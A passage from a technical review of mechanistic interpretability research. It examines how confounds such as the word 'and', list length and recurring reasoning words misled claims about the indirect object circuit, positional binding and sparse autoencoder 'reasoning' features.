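| Absolute positions | changed | same |
| Distance between mentions | changed | same |
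| Order of giver and recipient | same | same |
| "and" | same | changed |
| Effect that survives | 93% | 43% |

The three changes together rule out the distance between mentions as the main content of the signal, but not the order of the names. If the signal just meant "this was the second name in the sentence", replacing "and" in the second experiment should have made little difference, but it removed more than half the effect.

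Substitutes other than "alongside" also weakened the effect. "Including" kept 29% of it, "besides" 33%, a comma 34%, "with" 47% and "plus" 68%. "With" and "alongside" both lost more than half the effect even though they give acceptable sentences, so the losses are probably not due to ungrammatical prompts alone, such as "When Mary including John went to the store".

Kissane and colleagues conclude that the signal depends only on which side of "and" a name is on, which is a little too strong. If nothing else mattered, replacing "and" should have removed nearly all of the signal, but between 29% and 68% of it remained. Perhaps the features respond weakly to other words that join two things. The layer 3 feature, for example, is also active after "or".

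This is an error in labelling a feature, the same as calling a feature "country" when it tracks the last capitalised word. The signal is real and has a large effect, but "positional" described a property that only coincided with the true one in the tested prompts. The error was mild because the researchers had presented their account of the signal as a guess.

The features also showed that the name "S-inhibition head" misdescribes part of one head's function. Kissane and colleagues followed one path through the circuit, from the output of layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 (head 6 of layer 8) to a name mover (9.9). When the giver comes after "and", this path lowers the name mover's attention to the name after "and", as expected of an S-inhibition head. When the giver comes before "and", the path raises attention to the name after "and", which is now the recipient. The head matters in both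 cases, but in half the prompts it partly promotes the right answer rather than suppressing the wrong one. An average over both name orders hides this because both effects increase the logit difference.

Around the same time, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) also came across "and", using a different method, in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. They traced the features behind the answer "Mary" in two prompts that differed only in the order of the first two names. The same heads were involved in both prompts, but the features were completely different.

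Their account also helps explain why "and" has such an influence. An induction head attends to whatever followed the earlier mention of the current word. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John", the word after the first "John" is "and", so the induction head brings information about "and" to the second "John". Later heads use this information to find the name that comes after "and", which is "Mary". When the order is "Mary and John", the word after the first "John" is "went", so the model can't use this route and relies instead on a feature that marks "Mary" as a central person in the text.

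Ge and colleagues analysed only two prompts, and they acknowledge that their analysis is specific to those inputs and might not generalise. Still, their explanation agrees with the substitution experiments, which used many prompts and a different method.

### Repeating the right answer

The other shared property is that only the giver's name occurs twice. The second step of the algorithm discards repeated names, so if both names were repeated, it would discard both and leave nothing to output.

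Wang and colleagues thought of this and used it to attack the model. They inserted a sentence that repeated the recipient's name, such as "Mary had a good day", after the prompt introduced the two people and before John gave something away. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of prompts instead of 0.7%. When they inserted the same sentences about John as a control, the logit difference rose slightly to 3.64 and the error rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors.

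They took this as a successful use of their circuit, because it led them to predict a weakness that the model really had. But the result also counts against the circuit, because an algorithm that discards both names should do no better than chance, and the model still preferred the right name in more than three quarters of the prompts. They also tested only the full model on these prompts, not the circuit.

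Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested both. Their DoubleIO prompts mention the recipient twice, by adding "Mary was happy" just before John gives the drink. Their TripleIO prompts add another sentence, "Mary sat on a bench", to make it three times. They computed faithfulness simply as the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's:

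| | Original | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit's logit difference | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Model's logit difference | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Faithfulness | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

A faithfulness of 2.586 is a poor result because a circuit is supposed to explain what the model does, and here the model gets markedly worse while the circuit performs as before. Judged only by its own performance, the circuit would have looked impressively stable, even on prompts that its algorithm cannot solve.

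### How ablation gave the circuit the answer

Nainani and colleagues traced this strange success to the ablation procedure. They call the effect "S2 hacking", where S2 is the second mention of the subject, meaning the giver. It works as follows:

1. In the original prompts only the giver is repeated. The researchers who mapped the circuit therefore found that one route into the duplicate token and induction heads mattered, the one from the giver's second mention. They included that route and left out the routes from other positions.
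2. To test the circuit, an experimenter replaces everything outside it with averages. On a DoubleIO prompt, this wipes out the information that "Mary" has occurred twice.
3. The heads in the circuit now detect a single repetition, that of "John". In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the circuit, its attention to "John" is more than twice as strong.
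4. The S-inhibition heads turn the name movers away from John, and the name movers copy "Mary".

The test in effect supplies the answer. The experimenter has to know who the giver is to leave the right position intact, and once John is the only name the circuit can detect as repeated, only one name is left to choose. The same thing happens with the original prompts, but it can't be seen there because John really is the only repeated name.

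The original account of the mechanism was right but incomplete. The model does use the route from the second mention of the giver. But the circuit as described reproduces the model's behavior only when the recipient's name is not repeated, and every prompt used for the original finding met that condition.

### Does the circuit generalise?

Nainani and colleagues conclude more optimistically that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. They searched for new circuits on the DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts, and found all 26 original heads and all 110 original connections again. They had to add only ten connections for DoubleIO, from the recipient's second mention, and those ten plus another ten from the third mention for TripleIO, so the overlap with the original circuit was 92% for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO. Most of the original heads also attended to nearly the same places as before,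 with changes typically within 0.05.

The model does not seem to have a separate set of heads for prompts with two repeated names. When the researchers measured the effect of every head in the model, not just those already in the circuit, they found no important new ones.

But the overlap figures understate the difference. Leaving out ten of 120 connections moved the circuit's faithfulness from 0.77 to 1.285, which means it went from performing worse than the model to performing better. Even the enlarged circuits, at about 0.77 for DoubleIO and 0.79 for TripleIO, are less faithful than the original was on its own prompts.

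More importantly, the reused heads don't explain how the model gets the answer. When both names are repeated, the duplicate token heads detect both repetitions, so something must favour "Mary" over "John". The algorithm has no step for this, yet the model ranks the right name higher in about 89% of DoubleIO prompts. Nainani and colleagues found a clue in a previous token head, 2.2, which favours whichever name came first. The model does perform better when the recipient comes first, but this head can't fully explain the result, and they leave the rest to future work.

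Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, raise a more basic doubt about whether this task has a single circuit. They searched GPT-2 for a small subnetwork that could do the task with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The two subnetworks had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, with 96 in common, an overlap of 4.1%. Each ranked the right name above the wrong one in 100% of prompts. When they removed either subnetwork from the full model, accuracy fell to about 46%, so both passed the usual test for being needed.

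A subnetwork that can do the task may not be the one the model normally uses, because an optimiser searching for any working set of connections can put together a route that plays little part when the whole model is running. Chen and colleagues argue that the alternative subnetworks are part of normal operation, not just backups. Either way, their result weakens the inference from reuse. If several nearly separate subnetworks can do the task, finding the same 26 heads on new prompts shows that those heads still take part, but not that they are the mechanism.

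### One circuit for each name order

More recent evidence comes from Franco and colleagues, whose method traces a separate circuit for each prompt without patching or averaging over prompts. From a single run of the model, it identifies which earlier components caused each head to attend where it did, and through which directions in the activations. They applied it to 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of template and name order, leaving out any that the model got wrong.

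In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clean groups, one for each name order. Within a group, the choice among the fifteen templates made no clear difference. For this model, the fifteen wordings therefore amounted to something like one prompt family.

The contrast is sharpest at name mover 9.9, which appears in both groups but receives very different signals. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", and the match draws the name mover's attention to "Kelly". This agrees with the earlier finding that head 8.6 promotes the recipient when the giver comes first. When the recipient comes first, it is not the second item in the pair, and the name mover relies on vaguer cues about parallel structure.

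The claim that head 9.9 copies the name it attends to still holds. But a single account of how the head finds that name would be correct for only one name order, so it too would be incomplete. This is not strictly a case of spurious invariance, because the original prompts included both orders, but averaging over them hid the difference.

Other parts of the circuit stayed constant. Induction head 5.9 received almost identical signals in both groups. Sometimes nearly the same signal went to different heads. The signal head 3.2 received when the giver came first closely matched the one head 4.7 received when the recipient came first.

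Franco and colleagues used the same fifteen templates as the 2022 study, so all 3,000 of their prompts had "and" between the names. Head 5.9 was stable across these prompts, but that doesn't show how it would behave without "and", or that it is the core of the mechanism. It is also in one of the two layers whose output changed so much in the substitution experiments.

Franco and colleagues also studied the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, using the multilingual model mGPT. Its circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. But all sixteen sentence patterns, four in each language, join the names with "and", "y", "et" or "e". Translating the prompts therefore kept the conjunction, as paraphrasing them had, and did not test whether the circuits depend on it.

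"And" may itself be too narrow a description. To label the signal from head 8.6 to head 9.9, Franco and colleagues collected passages of ordinary text and code in which it was strong. Many contain pairs without any "and", such as the arguments "col1, col2" in a computer program. Perhaps the model tracks second items in pairs, and "and" is just the most common sign of a pair in English. That would help explain why "plus" preserved more of the effect than "including". This is only a hypothesis, because a language model wrote the label and the researchers call such labels suggestive.

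Templates that are varied enough for one model may also be too uniform for another. In Pythia-160M, which is about the same size as GPT-2 small, the circuits grouped by wording instead of by name order. One difference came from the phrase "commuting to the station", which puts an extra "to" in the prompt. The model used an additional head at the second "to", apparently to distinguish it from the first. In the larger Gemma-2 2B, the circuits didn't group cleanly by either wording or name order.

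### A property that all these studies kept

Each follow-up removed one confound and left others in place. Kissane and colleagues replaced "and" but still repeated only the giver, while Nainani and colleagues repeated the recipient but still wrote "John and Mary". In all the prompts described here, including the adversarial ones, the giver is the last person mentioned before the blank.

So a cruder rule, "choose the name that was not mentioned last", gives the right answer every time, including on the DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts, where discarding repeated names fails. Two S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, behave in a way that is consistent with this rule. On DoubleIO prompts, they attend mainly to the second "John" even in the full model, although "Mary" is also repeated. They might do so because John is the giver or because his name is the most recent.

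A prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John, who had driven Mary there, gave a drink to" would separate these explanations, because Mary is still the recipient but her name now appears last. If heads 7.3 and 7.9 still attend to "John", recency can't be the reason.

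## Fixed positions: how models retrieve items from short and long lists

A model that reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" should answer "Ann". To do so, it has to keep track of which person goes with which food. Researchers call this binding. Longer lists have shown that the answer's place in the list only partly explains how models retrieve it. Several studies concluded that models retrieve the answer by place, registering that "pie" is in the second clause and fetching the person from that clause, but the clearest evidence for this came from lists of only two or three clauses.

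Each clause adds a group of linked items to the list, such as Pete and jam. "Place" here means a group's position in the list, counted in groups rather than words.

### The evidence for retrieval by place

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used prompts that place, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model adds the same tag, or binding ID, to its activations for a person and their country, and answers a question by looking for the matching tag. They estimated the difference between the first and second tags and used it to swap the tags on the two countries. LLaMA-30B then placed Alice in Bangkok, and its accuracy on the original facts fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the tags on the people as well restored accuracy to at least 97%. Altering the model's information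 about where each token was in the text had little effect, so the tags don't simply encode token positions, but they could still encode each pair's rank (first or second).

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives rank a central role in its account of Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. The researchers replaced the activation at the end of the prompt with one from a second story, which had new drinks and put the characters and containers in the opposite order. The model's answer then changed from, say, coffee to beer, the other drink in the original story. Beer wasn't the correct answer to either story, but it had the same position in the original story as the correct answer had in the second.

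These are good experiments, but all the lists had two or three groups, and every question asked for the last item in a group, such as the country or the drink.

Two other studies used seven groups. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, gave Llama-7B lists such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", followed by "Box F contains the". They found a circuit of 72 attention heads that matched the full model's accuracy of 66%. In two of the circuit's four sets of heads, about 70% of the heads encoded the correct object's position. The researchers concluded that the model "primarily" uses positional information, so it may use other information too. The same circuit recovered at least 88% of the accuracy of three fine-tuned versions of the model, and its heads had the same roles in them. The circuit was therefore stable across models,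 but every prompt had seven boxes and the same layout.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found a direction in the activations of Llama2-7B along which an item's rank in a list increases. Adding filler words before the list barely affected it, so it tracked order, not token position. Moving an activation along this direction changed the answer, though not always to the expected item. When a list began with coffee, stone, map, coat and string, one step changed the answer from coffee to stone and two steps changed it to map. Three steps gave map again and four gave string, so the model never answered "coat". The researchers attributed this to each rank covering a range of values, so that a step can stay within one range or jump over the next. The skipped item also looks, in hindsight, like an early sign that ranks in the middle of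 a list are hard to tell apart.

### Three mechanisms that normally agree

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups. They distinguish three ways in which a model might retrieve an answer:

- The positional mechanism stores the rank of the group in question and retrieves the item from the group with that rank.
- The lexical mechanism stores the word in the question and retrieves the item that goes with it.
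- The reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to the answer itself, and follows it back to the place where the answer occurs.

The third works around a limit of language models, whose attention only looks backwards. When a model processes "Ann" in "Ann loves pie", it has not yet read "pie", so it can't attach "pie" to "Ann" for later use. But when it reaches "pie", it can store a pointer to "Ann" there and retrieve that pointer when the question mentions pie.

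In an ordinary prompt all three mechanisms lead to the same item, so correct answers cannot show which one the model used. The researchers therefore built pairs of prompts in which patching makes the mechanisms disagree:

| | Original prompt | Counterfactual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| List | Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea | Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea |
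| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

They ran the model on the original prompt, but replaced the activation at the last token with the one from the counterfactual prompt. They did this just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer. The new answer depends on what the activation carries:

| Content of the patched activation | Answer from the original list |
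|---|---|
| The rank "second" | jam, from the second group |
| The name "Ann" | ale, which goes with Ann |
| A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that affects retrieval | tea, as before |

An answer of "pie" could also mean that the activation contains the finished answer instead of a pointer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by replacing "pie" in the counterfactual prompt with "cod", which does not occur in the original list. If the activation contained the finished answer, the model would still answer "cod", but a pointer could not retrieve a word missing from the list. The model did not answer "cod" when they patched at the usual layer, but it did when they patched one layer later, after retrieval, so the earlier activation contained a pointer.

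When a lexical or reflexive pointer matched nothing in the list, the model fell back on position. The seven-box study's test for position used activations from a list with entirely different boxes and objects, so neither the label nor the object could match anything in the original list. Such a test can show that positional information is present and usable, but it probably exaggerates how much the model relies on position when the other pointers work.

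### What happens in the middle of a long list

Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They ran all nine models on two tasks, and two of the models on all ten tasks, whose subjects ranged from music festivals to Python dictionaries.

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer when the patched rank was at the start or end of the list. For ranks in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour. Many of the other answers came from groups near the patched rank, as if the signal meant "around tenth" instead of "tenth".

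The other two mechanisms supplied the missing precision. The reflexive mechanism dominated when the answer came first in its group, the lexical mechanism dominated when it came last, and both contributed when it was in the middle. Studies that only asked for the last item were therefore unlikely to find the reflexive mechanism, however many groups they used.

Longer lists also make longer prompts, so length could have been a confound. The researchers padded shorter lists with irrelevant sentences until every prompt was as long as one with 20 groups, and the pattern still followed the number of groups. They also chose the wording for each group at random from 12 phrasings, and the results stayed the same. A researcher who tried all 12 phrasings only on lists of two groups would have had no reason to doubt the positional account.

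Adding about 10,000 tokens of filler did weaken the lexical mechanism. It also removed nearly all positional information from the first half of the list, except for the first group.

To check whether the three mechanisms were enough, the researchers combined them in a formula for the score of each group i:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) · [i = l] + w_ref(r) · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to, and the weights w come from fitting the formula to data. The bracket [i = l] is 1 if i equals l and 0 otherwise. The positional term N is a bell curve around p, whose width σ depends on p. The lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of a single group, while the positional term raises the scores of p and its neighbours.

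On the music task, the formula's predictions for Gemma-2-2b had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 means identical. The paper calls this "95% agreement", but the researchers compared the predictions with probabilities averaged over 150 interventions at a time, so the figure does not mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers.

A purely positional account scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from giving every group the same probability. That comparison is harsh, because this version put all its probability on one group. When the researchers kept only the positional term but let it be imprecise, it scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item the model had to retrieve. So a large part of the improvement comes from allowing this imprecision, and the rest from the other two mechanisms.

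### Why two items were not enough

In a list of two groups, the second group is also the last and the only one that isn't first. If patching makes the model select it, the signal could mean "second", "last" or "not the first". A model that only marked the two ends of the list would pass every test of the positional account.

A list of two also has no middle. Both groups are at an edge, where the positional signal is sharpest, and each has only one neighbour, so blurring between neighbours can't show up as a gradual spread of answers. Adding a third group creates one middle position, but the effect was still weak there. As the researchers increased the number of groups from 3 to 20, the positional mechanism became steadily less reliable in the middle.

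The positional account was therefore partly right but too broad. Models do use rank, and they may use little else for the first and last groups. But researchers had shown the positional mechanism mainly for short lists, which was not enough evidence to call it general.

Even with the longer lists, it is unclear whether the model represents the final group of 20 as "twentieth" or as "last", because the original and counterfactual lists in the published example have the same number of groups. Patching from a list of four into a list of six would separate the two possibilities, since "fourth" and "last" would then lead to different answers.

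Researchers still use short lists. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) tests for binding IDs with two pairs, and counts an intervention as successful if the model gives the other entity's attribute. Because the list contains only one other attribute, this test cannot show whether the altered signal stood for a particular rank or just for "the other one".

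### A property that the models shared

The long-list study concluded that its results "point to a universal strategy". But all nine models also used rotary position encoding in every layer. This method gives attention heads information about token positions, and many newer models vary it between layers or leave it out of some.

In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) applied the same counterfactual test to 22 models, with 20 groups per list. The positional mechanism had the largest share of the three in all 13 models that had the same rotary encoding throughout, while the lexical or reflexive mechanism had the largest share in all nine hybrid models. The positional share ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5 72B to 22% in Gemma-4 2B.

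These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models with the same size and training settings. Restricting some layers to a short window of nearby tokens did not make retrieval less positional, but also removing the position encoding from the remaining layers cut the ratio of positional to other retrieval from 0.30 to 0.14. The three mechanisms seem to be common across models, though their proportions vary.

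Training data can also affect how much a model relies on position versus content. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), models trained only on text relied mainly on position, while a model also trained on images mostly matched content. Retrieval by position tends to fail on lists longer than those in training, so a correct account of how a model handles short lists may not reliably predict where it will fail.

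### Circuits that record where a component acts

Some circuit discovery methods hide this kind of confound by ignoring position. They give each connection a single score for the whole prompt, usually by summing its effects over all tokens. An attention head might read from the correct group in a short list but from several neighbouring groups in a long one. The circuits found for the two lists may still contain the same connections, and so have an overlap of 1, even though the head behaves differently.

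In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) identify two further problems with adding up a connection's effects across tokens. A connection that helps at one token and hurts at another can score near zero. And a connection with small effects at many tokens can outrank one with a large effect at a single important token. They measured both problems in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task by ranking connections in different ways. Preventing the cancellation changed 17.1% of the connections in the top 1%, compared with 3.9% when they applied the same ranking method to different samples of prompts. For the second problem, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

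Their method scores each connection separately at each token, and also scores the routes by which an attention head carries information from one token to another. This is simple when all prompts have the same length, but "war" and "Black Plague" take up different numbers of tokens. The researchers therefore divide each prompt into labelled spans, so that both phrases count as "subject", and add up scores only within a span. People can write the labels, or a language model can, preferably when given information about which tokens most affect the model under study.

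The resulting circuits were much smaller for the same faithfulness. On prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the model must continue with a later year, they had orders of magnitude fewer connections. They also show where in the prompt each connection matters, so a researcher comparing short and long lists could see a change that a single score per connection would hide.

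But the spans must come in the same order in every prompt. The indirect object prompts come in two name orders, so Haklay and colleagues had to split them into two datasets. Within each dataset, the span labelled "indirect object" is always in the same place, so a connection that matters there might depend on the name's role in the sentence or on its place among the names. The label makes the first explanation look more certain than it is. Comparing circuits from the two datasets can help separate the explanations. Putting both names in one span would allow a single dataset but would mix their signals.

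The same limit applies to lists. Suppose a researcher labels one span "the group in question", but every prompt asks about the third group. The method may find a small and faithful circuit for that span, but it can't show whether the circuit reads from whichever group the question asks about or always from the third. The circuit might fail when the question asks about a different group, much as the box circuit found on prompts about the first object failed on prompts about the eighth.

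## Recurring words: sparse autoencoder features said to encode reasoning

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 work through a problem in writing before they answer. Several research groups have used sparse autoencoders to look for features that encode the reasoning itself, and have found features that are much more active on these written traces than on ordinary text. But words such as "wait", "but" and "let" are also much more common in traces, and they recur across reasoning datasets, just as "and" recurred in every template for the indirect object task. A feature that responds only to these words could therefore look like a stable reasoning feature on every dataset.

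### How researchers select reasoning features

The usual method compares two collections of text. George Ma and colleagues used it in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* to collect candidates, which they then tried to discredit. They took 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 passages of general text, each cut to 64 tokens, and recorded every feature's highest activation in each text. They then calculated Cohen's d for each feature:

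d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on ordinary text) / pooled standard deviation

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Ma and colleagues kept the 100 features with the highest d in each configuration (a combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset). In the 14 main configurations, the average d of these features was between 0.675 and 1.043, so they separate the two kinds of text.

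Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, built the words into the selection itself. They compared DeepSeek-R1's traces with ordinary worked solutions to the same problems, and chose ten words that suggest reasoning and are much more common in the traces. Each feature i then got a score:

score(i) = P(i) · H(i)^0.7 − Q(i)

P(i) is the feature's share of all feature activity near the ten words (from two tokens before to three after), and Q(i) is its share everywhere else. H(i) runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for features that respond more evenly to all ten words. The researchers kept the 200 highest-scoring of 65,536 features, read examples of each, and judged that 46 represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

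The researchers offered two further kinds of evidence. The first was steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. The best feature raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 53.3% to 66.7%, a gain of four problems out of 30. Another feature made the traces up to 20.5% longer. The researchers had already picked the features that did best on a different mathematics benchmark, so some of the improvement on that benchmark may be luck.

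The second was a search for the same features at earlier stages of training. None of the 46 appeared in a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model with ordinary text, and only 4% appeared when the base model was given reasoning traces. Between 51% and 60% appeared when the researchers used both the traces and the reasoning model. This counts against the simplest sceptical account, because a feature that merely detects "wait" in the input should also appear when the base model is given text containing "wait". But a model that has learned to write "wait" may need new features to help produce it, and those would appear at the same stage as features for reasoning.

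Other studies make similar claims. Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, report that moving a few features from a run with written reasoning into a run without it made the correct answer more probable. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) starts with features that make the keywords of a reasoning strategy more likely, and reports a 7-percentage-point gain from using features to redirect models that had made errors.

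### Why the same words keep turning up

Models can learn to solve problems without using these words, which suggests that reasoning does not require them. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. In 18 cases, developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that did not use the word. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18 cases the word stayed below 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 models fine-tuned on reasoning traces began using it, and the median across all 14 was 3.54 occurrences per 1,000 tokens.

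The datasets share words partly because they share a source, DeepSeek-R1. The mathematics dataset that Ma and colleagues used contains traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini. Galichin and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1's traces to choose their words, train their sparse autoencoder and score its features, and the model they studied had also learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces.

Ma and colleagues repeated the selection in Gemma-3 models on a second dataset of general questions and found that only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features were the same. Random choice from 16,384 features would give fewer than one shared feature, so chance does not explain the overlap, but most of the candidates seem specific to one dataset. Only the shared features are at risk of spurious invariance. Those that the researchers studied in detail responded to mathematical notation, formal connectives and phrases about planning.

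### Why a sparsity penalty favours the cue

Ma and colleagues back their claim that sparsity favours cue words with a theorem. They model an activation on reasoning text as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue that is the same in every trace, such as "wait", and a is the cue's strength. The vector g represents the varied content of the reasoning and is spread randomly and evenly over k − 1 other directions. The overall strength of this content is b, so b·g has an expected squared length of b² for any k.

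The sparse autoencoder represents h with a list of feature activations z, chosen to minimise

‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty of λ per unit of feature activity. The model uses the case most favorable to the autoencoder, in which its dictionary W already contains all k directions, at right angles to one another. The best z then comes from moving the value in each direction towards zero by λ/2, or setting it to zero if it was smaller than λ/2.

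The cue loses λ/2 once and otherwise survives. The varied content has to pay in every direction, and its typical size in each one is only b/√(k − 1). When that falls well below λ/2, almost nothing is left. The theorem puts a limit on the expected squared size of what remains:

E[z₂² + … + z_k²] ≤ b² · √(2/π) · (1/u) · exp(−u²/2), where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

Suppose the cue and the varied content are equally strong (a = b = 1) and λ is 0.5. The cue keeps 56% of its squared size. The exact formula in the proof gives these figures for the varied content:

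| Directions the varied content covers | Share of its squared size that survives |
|---|---|
| 4 | 42% |
| 25 | 8.5% |
| 100 | 0.2% |

A second theorem covers autoencoders that keep only the K largest values instead of using a sparsity penalty. If K is fixed, the share of the varied content they can keep also falls towards zero as the number of directions grows.

So the autoencoder keeps the fixed cue and largely discards the varied content, even if both are equally strong and its dictionary could express both. But the theorem doesn't require v₁ to represent a word. If a model marked every change of plan with one fixed direction, the autoencoder would keep that direction by the same calculation. The theorem shows how features for cue words could displace features for reasoning, but only experiments can show whether this happens.

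### Adding the words without the reasoning

Comparing reasoning traces with ordinary text leaves out text that contains words typical of reasoning but no reasoning, and reasoning written without those words. Ma and colleagues tested both.

To get the words without the reasoning, they ranked the tokens in the reasoning texts by how strongly each one activated a feature on average. They inserted three of the feature's top ten tokens into ordinary 64-token passages, at the start, spread through the text or in place of other words. They also tried inserting pairs and triples of tokens that often occur together. For each of eight such strategies, they compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones, again using Cohen's d, and classified the feature by its strongest response:

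| Label | Cohen's d | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | at least 0.8 | below 0.01 |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | below 0.01 |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | below 0.05 |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2 | or at least 0.05 |

In the 14 main configurations, 45% to 90% of the candidates fell into one of the first three classes. The abstract of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* gives this range for all 22 configurations, but the appendix has figures as low as 43% in two older Gemma models and as high as 96% where the researchers selected features by another measure.

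The range includes small effects. Across the main configurations combined, 74% of candidates responded at least weakly, but only 44% met the threshold for a large effect. In the two older Gemma models, no more than 8% met it. Choosing the best of eight strategies raises the numbers somewhat, but chance alone can't explain them, since a d of 0.2 is about three standard errors with samples of this size.

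In one configuration of Gemma-3-12B, the candidate features' average activation was 417 on ordinary passages, 550 after three words were inserted, and 558 on real reasoning text. By average, inserting three words seems to have almost the same effect as a passage of reasoning. The match is weaker in the medians, which were 26, 69 and 144, so a few very high values raise the averages considerably.

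### Keeping the reasoning without the words

The second test was for context-dependent features, which the inserted words had hardly affected. Ma and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a feature's top tokens and the reasoning samples that activated it most. Gemini guessed what the feature responds to, then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- text without reasoning that fits the guess, which counted if the feature's activation exceeded half its highest value on the reasoning samples;
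- paraphrases of the strongest reasoning samples that avoid the suspected wording, which counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that value.

Gemini wrote five of each per round for up to ten rounds, stopping once three of each kind had succeeded. It then gave a verdict on the feature.

It judged none of the 248 features tested in the main configurations to be a genuine reasoning feature, with high confidence in 236 cases. It also found none among another 126 features from the remaining configurations. In a tally of 153 features, three quarters needed no more than two rounds of search.

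Feature 4010 in Gemma-3-4B appears to detect the phrase "First, I need to". It activates strongly on the working for simple sums, such as adding two marbles to seven, and just as strongly on "First, I need to wipe the table. It is covered in crumbs from dinner." It does not activate on a paraphrase of the marble sum that begins "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally", although the paraphrase keeps all the arithmetic.

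Other cases are less convincing. One of the supposedly non-reasoning passages is about assembling a bookshelf, and its narrator works out which board goes at the bottom by looking for pre-drilled holes. This is a small piece of practical reasoning, and the paper's definition of reasoning includes deliberate planning. Some paraphrases have the opposite problem. In one, a passage about how to approach a question becomes a statement that generative AI is advancing rapidly, so the feature may not activate because no reasoning is left.

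The score of zero out of 248 also depends on how hard the test is to pass. With up to fifty attempts of each kind, a capable writer might find exceptions to almost any feature. Running the same search on features whose meaning is well established would show how many of them pass.

Ma and colleagues also tried steering, using the top three features from one configuration of Gemma-3-12B:

| Steering | Accuracy on AIME 2024 | Accuracy on GPQA Diamond (science) |
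|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Feature 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Feature 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Feature 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

They describe this as minimal change or degradation, which understates a fall from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing among GPQA's four options would score about 25%, so the intervention probably disrupted the model's output in general. The result is therefore little evidence about whether the features encode reasoning. It also doesn't contradict the gains Galichin and colleagues found, since they steered a different model with different features.

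### Objections and replies

Ma and colleagues require a reasoning feature to be active on reasoning in many domains, to stay inactive on typical reasoning phrases in other text, and to stay active when a paraphrase keeps the logic but changes the style. An obvious objection is that few features for any abstract concept might meet this definition. They reply that they made it strict on purpose, to exclude features that vocabulary alone can explain. They also limit their conclusion to single features chosen by comparing activations, so their results do not rule out that reasoning is spread over many features or takes a form that no single direction can capture. With that limit the definition seems fair, because "this feature encodes reasoning" is a strong claim about a single feature.

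A deeper objection is that the words may help carry out the reasoning. Galichin and colleagues report that an ablation experiment confirmed a functional role for their ten words. Earlier work also found that making a model write "wait" when it is about to stop can improve its answers. Ma and colleagues accept that wording can be a genuine part of how reasoning is expressed. They reply that a feature might make the model more likely to write "wait", and the word might then trigger checking that the model could already do. Steering the feature would then change the reasoning even though the feature represented only the word that triggered the checking.

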